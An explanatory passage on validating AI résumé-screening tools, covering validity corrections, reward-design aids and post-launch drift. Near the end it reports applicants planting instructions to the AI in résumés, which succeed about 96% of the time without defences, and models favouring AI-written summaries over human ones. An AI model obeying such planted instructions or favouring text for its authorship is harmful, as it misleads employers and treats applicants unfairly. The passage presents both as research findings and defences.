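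The formula assumes a linear relationship between score and performance, with the same scatter at every score, including scores at which the centre has hired nobody. It also can't help with a rejection rule. If the tool rejects everyone with an employment gap, no agent has one, so the spread on that item is zero and there is nothing to correct. An employer can therefore learn least from its own staff about rejection rules, which do the most damage when they are wrong.

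### The dispute over corrections

Published validities depend heavily on corrections like this one. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that psychologists had overcorrected for decades by applying a sound formula to the wrong studies.

Researchers can calculate U only if they know the spread of applicants' scores, which normally requires a predictive study. Restriction in a predictive study can be large if the employer used the test to choose people. But about 80% of validation studies are concurrent, with subjects who were hired some other way, such as by interview. Their test scores are restricted only to the extent that the test correlates with the method the employer used. According to Sackett and colleagues, if that correlation is 0.50 and the employer hired the top 30%, the spread of test scores is still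 0.90 of the original. Correcting a validity of 0.20 for this restriction raises it to 0.22.

Meta-analysts had still applied the large correction to every study. One European meta-analysis of mental ability tests covered 120 studies, only 20 of which gave information on range restriction. Correcting for restriction and for unreliable performance measures raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had used current employees. Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction when there is no sound basis for estimating the restriction, because a small underestimate is better than a large overestimate.

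Their follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), compares their estimates with those in a widely cited 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. The last column of the table gives a cautious estimate for each method that about 90% of settings should exceed.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
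| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Life-history questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Structured interviews replaced work samples and mental ability tests near the top of the ranking, and most of the best methods are now designed for a particular job. Newer data lowered the estimated validity of mental ability tests further. Sackett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century that found an average validity of 0.16 before correction and 0.23 after, which would drop ability tests from fifth place to twelfth.

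In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (2023), Oh, Mendoza and Le object to a general rule against correcting concurrent studies. Restriction can be present even when its size is unknown, and the amount varies by predictor. They estimate that the spread of employees' scores is typically about 90% of applicants' for personality traits but about 70% for mental ability. They also cite older meta-analyses in which concurrent and predictive studies produced similar correlations, which is hard to explain if only the predictive studies had much restriction. They propose estimating applicants' spread from national test norms, adjusted downwards because applicants for any one job resemble each other.

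Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can matter in a concurrent study. They calculate that it does so only when the new test correlates above 0.70 with the old selection method and the employer hired no more than about a tenth of applicants. They find it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

An employer with a résumé-screening tool might be one of the exceptions. Its recruiters chose the current staff by reading the same résumés that the tool now scores, so the tool's scores could be closely related to the recruiters' judgments. Oh and colleagues similarly expect newer assessments to correlate highly with the methods employers already use.

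Correcting for unreliable performance ratings means dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. LeBreton, Scherer and James (2015), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, argue that many impressive validities come from accepting very unreliable ratings and then correcting for them, not from better science. If the centre's supervisors rate agents with a reliability of 0.60, this correction raises the observed correlation from 0.20 to 0.26. Correcting for range restriction then raises it to 0.41, about double the observed figure, with no new data. The corrected figures in Campion's review of machine-learning tools are also about double the uncorrected ones.

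The evidence since then favours a low correlation between mental ability and job performance, whichever side is right about corrections. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and finds an average correlation of 0.16 before correction. Even if every sample had the restricted spread of 0.70 that Oh and colleagues describe, and ratings with a reliability of 0.60, the corrected figure would be only about 0.29. Dolan (2026), in *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed*, reports on a larger synthesis in the Journal of Business and Psychology, with over 109,000 workers in more than 200 recent samples, which found that ability tests predict overall performance less than half as well as the textbook benchmark. If that benchmark is the 0.51 from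 1998, the new figure is below 0.26.

Not everyone accepts a smaller role for these tests. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which Oh co-wrote, argues for continuing to use them in hiring and admissions.

### Borrowing a published validity

An operator who can't run a study may use a published validity figure, or a vendor may offer one. The choice of figure can decide whether a purchase looks worthwhile. Suppose the centre is considering a mental ability test that costs $80,000 a year. As before, it hires 20 people from the top 10% of applicants, and an agent one standard deviation above average is worth an extra $10,000 a year. With a validity of 0.51, the test would add about $179,000 in the first year, $99,000 more than it costs. With a validity of 0.23, it would add $80,730, only $730 more than it costs.

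The operator should therefore ask for the uncorrected correlation and for each correction made to it. A cautious operator would also plan around the last column of the table rather than the average. By that standard, the life-history questionnaire does better than the structured interview, although the questionnaire's average is lower. Sackett and colleagues suggest that some of the variation between settings comes from how carefully employers design their methods, so an operator who spends ten minutes on a form has little reason to expect even the average result.

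None of these figures is about AI résumé screening. Sackett and colleagues limited their review to established methods, and say they are eager to see comparable evidence on newer ones. A vendor that cites 0.42 because its tool asks "structured" questions is using a figure from interviews in which someone planned the questions around a job. The low figure for years of experience is more relevant to operators, who commonly require "at least five years". But it doesn't show that every kind of experience is a weak predictor. Four years of diagnosing unfamiliar faults could matter a great deal to the support centre even if four years of employment in general does not.

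The revised estimates reduce validity less when employers combine several methods. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every possible combination of five common predictors, and that average fell only from 0.51 to 0.47.

### Evidence from other employers

Several kinds of evidence can partly replace a local study, but some test only the vendor's product and would give the same results whatever the operator had typed.

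| Substitute | Main assumption | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a similar job | The tasks, applicants, settings and measure of work are all alike | The product, unless both employers use the same settings |
| Synthetic validity | A skill predicts the same part of the work in different jobs | The operator's choice of skills and weights, but not how well the tool measures them |
| Pooling a vendor's customers | Customers measure comparable things | The product on average, or a setting that many customers share |
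| Constructed résumé pairs | The job description is right | How well the model follows instructions |
| Advancing some low-scored applicants | The employer measures later work well | The operator's own settings |

Psychologists call it transporting validity when an employer relies on a study of a similar job elsewhere. If another company's support agents also diagnose unfamiliar faults, and its tool predicted lasting fixes, the centre has some reason to expect the same. But the software rarely comes with the settings another operator chose. A vendor's excellent result at a company that screened for diagnostic experience would be no evidence for a centre that uses the same product to screen for speed.

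A transported result can also make a small local study more informative. Suppose studies of similar jobs with similar settings average 0.25, and true correlations vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.10. The centre then follows 60 hires and observes only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.13. Weighting each figure by its precision (1 divided by the square of its uncertainty) gives

(100 × 0.25 + 59 × 0.05) / (100 + 59) = 0.18.

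The local result wouldn't have been convincing by itself, but here it lowers the estimate by more than a quarter. Sackett and colleagues point to this Bayesian way of combining evidence and stress that a local study still has value even when there is a published average. However, the combined estimate depends on the starting figure, and there may be no comparable studies to supply one for a prompt the manager wrote last week.

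Synthetic validity goes further and builds an estimate from parts of jobs. An analyst divides the work into components, looks up how well each skill predicts each component in other jobs, and combines the results. Suppose diagnosing faults and explaining fixes matter equally at the centre, and research on other jobs gives these correlations:

| Skill | With diagnosing faults | With explaining fixes |
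|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Clear writing | 0.05 | 0.35 |

If the two skills correlate 0.20 with each other and the two parts of the job correlate 0.30, a score that weights both skills equally should correlate with overall performance at

(0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.35) / √[(2 + 2 × 0.20) × (2 + 2 × 0.30)] = 0.36.

Technical knowledge alone would give 0.31. The manager can thus compare sets of weights before hiring anyone, which few other methods allow. But the estimate will ignore any component the analyst leaves out, such as lasting fixes. It also assumes that the tool measures the skills as accurately as the tests in the original research did, and a language model's impression of someone's technical knowledge from a résumé may be much less accurate.

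Hough and Oswald favour this approach, particularly for new jobs and jobs whose content has changed, and think databases of published correlations could support it. But they note that researchers haven't yet adopted a standard way to classify skills and types of performance. Until they do, two analysts could divide the same job differently and reach different estimates.

A vendor can solve the sample-size problem more easily than any single customer. Fifty customers with 20 hires each would provide 1,000 outcomes, enough to detect a correlation of 0.10. The vendor should calculate the correlation within each company and then average the results. If it pooled all the hires instead, a company with both high-scoring applicants and supervisors who give generous ratings could create a correlation that exists within none of the companies.

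The average can still hide a misspecification. Suppose the tool correlates 0.25 with good work at 45 companies and −0.10 at five others, whose operators chose bad settings. The average is 0.215, and the vendor could truthfully report strong evidence that its product works. It couldn't identify the five companies, because with 20 hires each, correlations vary by about 0.23 by chance alone. It could learn more by grouping companies by a setting that operators chose. If 20 companies reject applicants with employment gaps and 30 don't, the vendor can compare how well the tool predicts good work in the two groups. However, the groups may differ in other ways, and the vendor still can't see how the rejected applicants would have worked.

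Constructed résumé pairs avoid the data shortage because a researcher can write as many as they like, but they don't test the job description.

### Advancing applicants the tool would reject

An employer can also collect the missing outcomes by interviewing some people it would normally turn down. Li and colleagues studied how an algorithm might choose them, using 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019.

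They compared two algorithms. The conventional one ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring one ranked them by the highest chance consistent with the data, called an "upper confidence bound". Suppose one applicant has a familiar background and an estimated chance of 20%, with a plausible range of 17% to 23%. Another has an unusual background and an estimated chance of 15%, with a plausible range of 5% to 27%. The conventional algorithm would pick the first applicant, and the exploring one would pick the second. If the second applicant does badly in the interview, the algorithm lowers its estimate for similar people, and the employer has lost one interview slot.

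| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share eventually hired | Black or Hispanic interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploration reduced accuracy somewhat in the short run, but both algorithms were still far more accurate than the recruiters. The exploring algorithm also selected many more people for interviews from groups that were rare in the company's past data, although it had no diversity target.

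The researchers had to estimate these hiring rates because the algorithms often chose people the company had never interviewed. One of their methods gives more weight to interviewed applicants who were unlikely to get an interview. Someone with a 5% chance represents 20 similar applicants, and someone with a 50% chance represents two. This works only if recruiters had no important information that the researchers lacked, a reasonable assumption here because the recruiters saw little beyond the application and never met the applicants. The method fails for applicants who had no chance of an interview, so an employer couldn't use it for people its automatic rules reject.

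Another method relied on the company assigning applications to recruiters at random, and on some recruiters being stricter than others. The support centre could do the same. Suppose two recruiters each get 1,000 random applications. The strict one interviews 100 people, of whom the centre hires 12. The lenient one interviews 200, of whom it hires 20. If the lenient recruiter would have picked everyone the strict one picked, the extra 100 interviews produced eight hires. This gives the centre some evidence about applicants just below the strict recruiter's standard without an experiment. At the company, applicants picked by strict recruiters did no better than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that the strict recruiters weren't spotting hidden talent.

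Li and colleagues worked from old records and didn't run either algorithm on live applications. The algorithms could learn only from people whom recruiters had interviewed, so the study can't show what would happen if a company interviewed applicants whom everyone had rejected. "Quality" in the study means being hired, not doing good work. For a small group of employees with performance ratings and promotion records, the algorithms' scores were more positively related to both than were the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters. The researchers call this evidence noisy.

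A small employer can hire across a wider range of scores without an exploring algorithm. The support centre could choose a tenth of its new agents at random from applicants in the bottom half of the tool's ranking who pass the interview, and hire the rest from the top half as usual. If the interview doesn't itself narrow the range of scores, the spread of scores among the new agents would rise from 0.60 to about 0.77 of the spread among applicants, and a convincing study would need about 120 hires instead of 194.

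If the tool's scores really correlate 0.32 with good work, each of those agents would be about half a standard deviation worse on average than one from the top half. With two such hires a year, the centre would lose about $10,300 annually, or nothing if the tool is useless. The study would still take six years, so the centre would probably have to combine its results with evidence from elsewhere.

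Rejection rules are a good place to begin, because the centre can't otherwise test them on its own hires. It could suspend the rule against employment gaps for a random fifth of applicants and see how the people it hires from that group do. A few successes among hires with gaps would show that some people with gaps can do the job, but not how they compare with other agents on average.

The centre would have to judge all these extra agents by lasting fixes, because counting closed tickets would only favour the speed prompt again.

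## Methods that reveal the error before launch

The manager can run the tool on last year's applications and see within minutes whom it would pick, whereas following real hires could take the support centre ten years. Several research groups have built aids that show people the consequences of a target, or of a set of weights, before anyone relies on it. These aids can show operators that their settings conflict with what they want, which may be enough to catch a mistake like optimizing for speed, although they can't show how the selected applicants would perform in the job.

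### Comparing who gets selected

*Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents FairTargetSim, a free web tool in which the user plays an employer building a hiring algorithm. The tool uses real people's results on 11 cognitive tests, which the researchers grouped into five traits: memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint. The user defines a good employee by setting five sliders for how much each trait matters, then sets them again for a different definition.

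For each definition, the software calculates a weighted average of each person's test scores, picks 100 "good" employees at random from the top 15%, and trains a model to recognise similar people. Charts compare the two models' accuracy, their rankings of particular applicants, and the gender, age, education and nationality of the people they select.

Different definitions of a good employee often led to major differences in who was selected. In one example, the median score of American candidates was 0.57 under one definition and 0.63 under the other. But Gala and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the simulator changes anyone's definition. Their data also doesn't include job performance, so it can't show which definition finds better workers.

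The support centre could make the same comparison with its own applications. Suppose 200 people apply, the centre shortlists 20, and speed and fault-finding correlate at −0.3 among applicants, as before. A shortlist based on the manager's stated weights (60 for speed, 40 for fault-finding) would share only eight or nine names with one based on weights of 25 and 75. The manager could then read the roughly 23 résumés that appear on only one list and decide which group looks more like good support agents.

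Comparing targets may matter more than comparing models. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) studied predictions used to allocate limited places and found that the choice of target can change the results considerably more than the choice among similarly good models of one target. An employer that tests three vendors' models against the same ticket counts could therefore miss the larger source of variation.

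Gala and colleagues suggest that employers that use current staff as examples ask several managers which employees they consider good, and give the managers' answers different weights. If the three agents another manager considers best produce a very different shortlist, the centre learns that its managers disagree about the job.

### Computer help in choosing a proxy

Software can also suggest the target itself. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) tested this on 48 people from science and engineering fields who had taken at least a machine-learning course or tutorial. Participants chose one proxy for whether the Covid pandemic had harmed a student's mental health and another for whether it had harmed the student's academic performance. Each proxy could be one of ten survey answers, or two joined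 by "or", for 55 options in total.

When participants tried a proxy, the software immediately trained a model on it and displayed the model's sensitivity, the share of affected students it identified. Each participant used two of the software's four versions, so 24 people used each version. One version made no recommendations, and the other three ranked the proxies by relevance to the goal, by the model's performance, or by both.

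People who saw no recommendations, or saw proxies ranked by performance, chose proxies that models could predict better but that were less relevant to the goal. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias". On average, these proxies were more than one standard deviation less relevant than those chosen in the other two versions. Participants without recommendations began with relevant proxies and drifted towards ones with higher sensitivity, probably because sensitivity, unlike relevance, was a number they could easily improve.

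Without recommendations from the software, people tried about 15 different proxies in under seven minutes. With its combined ranking, they looked at an average of 8.5 and finished in just under five minutes, although the difference in time could be due to chance.

A language model scored each proxy's relevance by comparing its wording with the goal's. Its judgements agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other, and the main result held when the researchers measured relevance from participants' own judgements. But similar wording is weak evidence of relevance in a job. "Closes support tickets quickly" sounds much like "good support agent", so it might well score higher than "customers rarely call back", even if the second is more relevant.

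Guo and colleagues caution that experts in a field may resist performance bias better than students. That might help the support-centre manager, who knows the work. But the manager will also see many numbers, such as how many applicants meet each criterion, and none of them measures relevance.

### Checking the tool's ranking against a person's

An operator who can't say what the weights should be may still be able to put a few applicants in order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a measure for the reward functions used in reinforcement learning. A stakeholder ranks several examples of behaviour, the reward function ranks the same examples, and the measure compares the two orders. Without ties, it is

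(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the driving example, a reward function gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car, while most people would prefer the parked car. These four options form six pairs, and the two rankings disagree on only this one, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

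Suppose the support-centre manager reads four résumés and ranks them B, D, A, C. Applicants A and B are from the earlier examples of weights.

| Applicant | Speed | Fault-finding | Manager's rank | Score with weights of 60 and 40 | Score with weights of 25 and 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 3 | 80 | 62.5 |
| B | 60 | 100 | 1 | 76 | 90 |
| C | 90 | 40 | 4 | 70 | 52.5 |
| D | 40 | 80 | 2 | 56 | 70 |

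The first set of weights agrees with the manager on three pairs of résumés and disagrees on three, which gives a score of 0. The second agrees on all six and scores 1. With only four résumés, each disagreement lowers the score by 0.33, so the manager should rank more. Twelve résumés make 66 pairs, so each disagreement lowers the score by only 0.03.

Muslimani and colleagues tested their measure on 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners. They used the grid of food and water from Booth and colleagues' study, in which experts had written faulty rewards. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 examples, then repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions.

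| Help given | Correct choices | Average time | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the reward functions | 65% | 661 seconds | 3.19 |
| Alignment measure | 93% | 334 seconds | 1.96 |
| Alignment measure and a chart of both rankings | 95% | 393 seconds | 1.83 |

The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant, but the difference in time was not. The reported times also exclude the work of making the expert's ranking. In the experiment, the researchers generated that ranking from the task's true measure of success, so the simulated expert never made a mistake.

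A manager can check the tool's scores against their own ranking of the résumés, but if they rank by speed, the wrong weights will pass the check. To make this less likely, the call centre could have an experienced agent rank the résumés too, or have the manager rank former agents whose work they remember. The ranking should be finished before anyone sees the tool's scores.

### Treating settings as evidence about the goal

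Most screening tools apply an operator's settings as if they were the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a system should instead treat them as evidence of what the person wants. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | setting) = P(setting | goal) × P(goal) / P(setting).

Suppose the support centre's goal is equally likely to be quick service or lasting fixes. If it were quick service, the manager would enter "closes tickets quickly" with a probability of 0.8. If it were lasting fixes, the manager might still enter it, with a probability of 0.4, because speed is easy to find on a résumé. Once the manager has entered it, the probability that the goal is quick service is

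(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.60 = 2/3.

The probability of lasting fixes is still 1/3, too high to ignore.

How much a setting reveals about what a person wants depends on the situations they had in mind when they chose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose designer rewards it for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on the maps the designer considered, so the robot can't infer that lava is safe.

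The manager's test cases could have the same gap. If every fast applicant in a trial batch was also good at diagnosing faults, the setting would have looked equally good for both goals. The probability that the manager would enter it might then have been 0.8 under either goal, so the entry would leave the probability of each goal at one half.

In computer simulations, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava sensor and could detect only that the terrain looked unfamiliar. The robots using the method chose routes that would turn out reasonably well even under the worst plausible interpretation of the reward. The experiments involved no human designers, and most of the test maps were at least 90% familiar terrain.

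A hiring tool could score applicants under each plausible goal. Suppose the weights are 60 and 40 if the goal is quick service, and 25 and 75 if it is lasting fixes. With the cut-off of 78 from the earlier example, A passes only if the goal is quick service, and B only if it is lasting fixes. C and D fall below 78 under either goal. The tool could therefore flag A and B for a recruiter to read.

If the tool had to rank A and B without help, it could average each candidate's scores, weighted by the probabilities of the two goals. B would lead by 80.7 to 74.2, although the manager's literal settings put A first. Comparing worst-case scores would also favour B, by 76 to 62.5, but it would rank an all-rounder with 77 for both qualities above B, despite the all-rounder's lower average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, since their robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including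 a pot of gold.

The result depends on the estimated probabilities. If the probability that the manager would enter the speed setting when the goal was lasting fixes were 0.7 instead of 0.4, the odds would be 53 to 47. A vendor could estimate such probabilities by describing a goal to operators and recording what they type, but it would also need a list of possible goals. If the centre's real goal is to keep agents from quitting, a calculation that considers only quick service and lasting fixes will miss it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that designers' errors are random, whereas operators may all favour whatever résumés happen to show.

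### Choosing cases that expose a fault

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same inference to choose which situation to show the designer next. Their program works out from the designer's current reward which other rewards are still plausible. It then searches for a new driving situation in which the designer's response would reduce the uncertainty most. The designer revises the reward to work there, and the process repeats.

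They tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The experts went through four rounds with each of three methods, in which the program proposed the most informative situation, the most crowded one, or a random one. Rewards designed with the most informative situations produced the fewest faults, such as collisions and driving off the road, in situations the experts hadn't seen.

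Crowded roads were less useful, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with crowding. In one revealing case, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars. In others, it narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the researchers' seven rules for counting faults, so a fixed list of checks would have missed these near misses.

For the support centre, the most informative pairs of résumés are those that plausible settings rank differently. Both sets of weights put B above C, so asking the manager about that pair wouldn't help choose between them. They rank A and B in opposite orders, so if the only possible goals are quick service and lasting fixes, a reliable answer about that pair would show which one the manager has in mind. An operator with ten minutes to spare should spend them on pairs like A and B rather than on the obviously strongest and weakest applicants.

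### Language models that ask the operator

A tool could also ask the question in words. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as a system's best expected result after getting the answer, minus its best expected result without asking.

Suppose there is a 2/3 chance that the support centre's manager wants quick service and a 1/3 chance that the manager wants lasting fixes, and the centre hires the top 10% of applicants. Based on the correlations given earlier for the two prompts, the speed prompt improves tickets closed by 0.88 standard deviations and lasting fixes by 0.35. If nobody asks the manager which goal is the true one, the speed prompt is the better choice, with an expected gain of 0.70 standard deviations. If the manager reveals the goal, the centre can use the prompt that suits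 that goal, and the expected gain rises to 0.85. At $10,000 per standard deviation and 20 hires a year, asking is worth about $29,000 in the first year.

Asking the manager what the tool should optimize assumes that the manager knows the answer. The manager would probably say yes to "Is speed important?" whether the goal was to close tickets quickly or to resolve them for good. A more useful question would be, "Would you rather hire someone who closes 50 tickets a day, 15 of which come back, or someone who closes 30 for good?"

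Language models haven't been good at asking clarifying questions. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models vague requests and let them question a simulated user before picking the intended task from 15 options. On average, the models chose correctly 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding. GPT-5.4 typically stopped asking questions within about two turns.

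On a smaller set of five products, with less vague requests, people acting as the assistant found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. When the models read the people's conversations instead of their own, their median accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%. They could interpret good answers about as well as people did, so their main weakness was in asking questions. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, and newer models may well ask better questions.

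Training can make a model much better at asking for missing information. Pranav M R and colleagues removed up to 15 details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share it recovered from 28% to 78%. Without questions, the trained and untrained versions both recovered about 14%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. When the trained model could choose when to stop asking, it tended to stop too early.

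In a preregistered study of 76 people (the researchers had published their plan in advance), the trained model also helped people reproduce a picture more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. But participants could look at the picture while they answered, whereas the manager has nothing similar to consult for the ideal agent and may confidently give wrong answers.

*An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026) describes TDINQ TalentScout, a recruiting product that questions the recruiter before searching for candidates. It covers up to seven topics: field, pay, location, role, education, experience and the number of people wanted. It asks at most four questions, one topic at a time, and then has the recruiter confirm the requirements even if some are still unknown. None of the seven topics covers what good work in the job looks like, so a recruiter could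 answer every question accurately and still search for the wrong people.

### What carries over from driving and grids to hiring

A hiring prompt is easier to test than a driving reward in one respect, because it doesn't require a simulator. The centre can compare ten versions of a prompt on 200 old applications in an afternoon.

Judging the result is harder for a hiring manager than for a robotics expert, who can see that a car has crashed. The manager can't tell from a shortlist who will be a good agent. The aids can help the manager notice that the tool has rejected someone obviously skilled at fixing faults, but they are unlikely to reveal that people with a certain qualification do worse after six months, because that doesn't show on a résumé.

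The range of possible settings is also much larger for a prompt than for the six feature weights that the experts in He and Dragan's study adjusted. A program could search through alternative weights, but a prompt can contain any requirement in any wording, so the program has to start from a list of goals that somebody thought of. A practical version for the centre might be to write down three or four plausible goals, draft settings for each, and look at the applicants whose results differ between settings.

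None of the driving or grid experiments tested untrained operators, and most had a right answer fixed in advance. They provide reasonable evidence that people make better choices when they can see what their settings do, but much less evidence about people who are mistaken about the goal itself. If the manager mistakenly believes that good agents are fast, the shortlist will look right to the manager, and the settings will match the manager's ranking and answers.

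### Whether operators would simply accept the aid's suggestions

Software meant to help operators avoid one mistake may lead them into another. In the study by Guo and colleagues, people mostly examined the proxies that the software listed, and their choices followed what it displayed. Those who saw performance scores chose less relevant proxies, apparently without noticing the effect. They were as satisfied and confident as everyone else, and they also rated their choices "moderately relevant".

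The same influence made the relevance scores useful. The researchers also saw participants think independently when a recommendation conflicted with their own view. But nobody in the study received deliberately wrong relevance scores, and Muslimani and colleagues didn't test a misleading ranking, so neither study can show how often people would catch a bad suggestion.

An aid can give the manager fewer suggestions to accept by showing two shortlists without recommending either, or by asking for the manager's own ranking before it displays a score. By contrast, a drafted set of weights with an "Apply" button makes agreeing the easiest action.

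Before selling a tool that drafts settings for operators, a vendor could test whether operators catch its mistakes. It could describe a job to a group of operators, then give half of them sensible draft settings and the other half settings with a deliberate mistake, such as a weight of 60 for speed in a job that consists of diagnosing unfamiliar faults. If 80% accepted the sensible draft and 75% accepted the faulty one, the operators' approval would be very weak evidence that the settings were right.

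## What changes after launch, and whether human review catches it

Suppose the support centre launches its tool with the prompt that specifies experience with unfamiliar faults. A panel of agents has approved the requirement, and the prompt did well in a study of current staff. That evidence applies to the applicants, software version and job at the time. All three can change while the settings stay the same.

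### Applicants who write with AI

Employers learn something from an application partly because a good one takes effort. Someone who understands faults can quickly write a specific, convincing letter about them. Someone who doesn't used to struggle, but chatbots have made it easy for them too.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the effect on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. By 2024, the same difference helped only as much as a $15 cut.

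Employers had good reason to care less about a proposal's score. Among workers hired before ChatGPT, those whose proposals scored three points higher were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, the score no longer predicted this. Workers who spent longer on a proposal still tended to do better work, but employers could no longer identify them from the text. Proposals from the website's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the AI tool's proposals that took longer tended to score lower.

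The proposals' scores varied more than before, so a screening tool could still have ranked workers by them. Its output would not have shown that the differences in scores were no longer meaningful.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. Compared with the market before ChatGPT, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This simulation is an extreme case, and the typical proposal took less than two minutes to write. A résumé with checkable facts should remain more informative.

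Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the website's AI tool in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the others served as a comparison group. Using the tool raised the textual match between a worker's letter and the job post by 1.3 standard deviations, and the increase was largest for workers who had previously written less tailored letters. Across the market, the correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, so any harm to employers may have been small or slow to appear.

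The employers on Freelancer.com began to adjust within a month, and experienced ones adjusted most, but a screening tool with a fixed prompt would keep rewarding the same text. Suppose a fifth of the support centre's applicants are good at diagnosing faults. At first, 40% of them describe an unfamiliar fault in detail on their résumés, as do 10% of the other applicants, so half of those who meet the requirement are good diagnosticians. A year later, most applicants paste the job advert into a chatbot, and the figures rise to 90% and 80%. Only 22% of those who meet the requirement are then good diagnosticians, compared with 20% of all applicants. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, although most of these applicants only want to write a decent application.

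The effect on human readers seems to be smaller. In experiments reported by Columbia Business School, generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less-qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters without getting them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

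A few applicants go further and put instructions to the AI in their résumés. In tests by Roy and colleagues, separating the résumé from the system's own instructions and setting explicit rules on who may change a decision could together cut the success rate of these instructions from about 96% to below 6%. Usually only the vendor can add these protections.

### Models that prefer AI-written text

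Language models may also favour an applicant for using AI, regardless of what the text reveals about the person. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They took 2,245 real résumés written before chatbots were widespread and had several models rewrite only the summary at the top. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human-written one for the same person.

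After adjustment for measurable features of the writing, GPT-4o picked its own summary over a human-written one an estimated 91% of the time. The rate ranged from roughly 84% to 91% for the five larger models, while the smallest model showed no such preference. Three of these models preferred their own summary even when human judges thought the human-written one was better.

The researchers then simulated a shortlist. Five people each entered two résumés, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the model, and the model picked four of the ten. Across 24 occupations, the AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

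These are 2024-era models, and in the paired comparisons they saw only the summaries, without a job description. Differences in qualifications would probably matter more in a real screen. "Self-preference" may also partly reflect a preference for a certain style, since GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Chen and Xiao likewise found that AI-polished prose was among the changes in presentation that most destabilized models' decisions.

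Two simple remedies helped. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced Llama 3.3 70B's preference from 79 to 30 percentage points, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. Letting each model vote alongside two very small ones reduced the preference to between 23 and 30 points. The second remedy could lead to more mistakes about qualifications, because small models made more of them in tests by Castleman and colleagues.

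The support centre's tool could therefore end up optimizing partly for which chatbot an applicant used. A test on old applications would miss this if few of those applicants had used a chatbot.

### New models, edited prompts and different work

Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configuration, including the screening rules, prompts, output format and permissions, not just the language model. By that standard, evidence about one configuration doesn't automatically apply to another.

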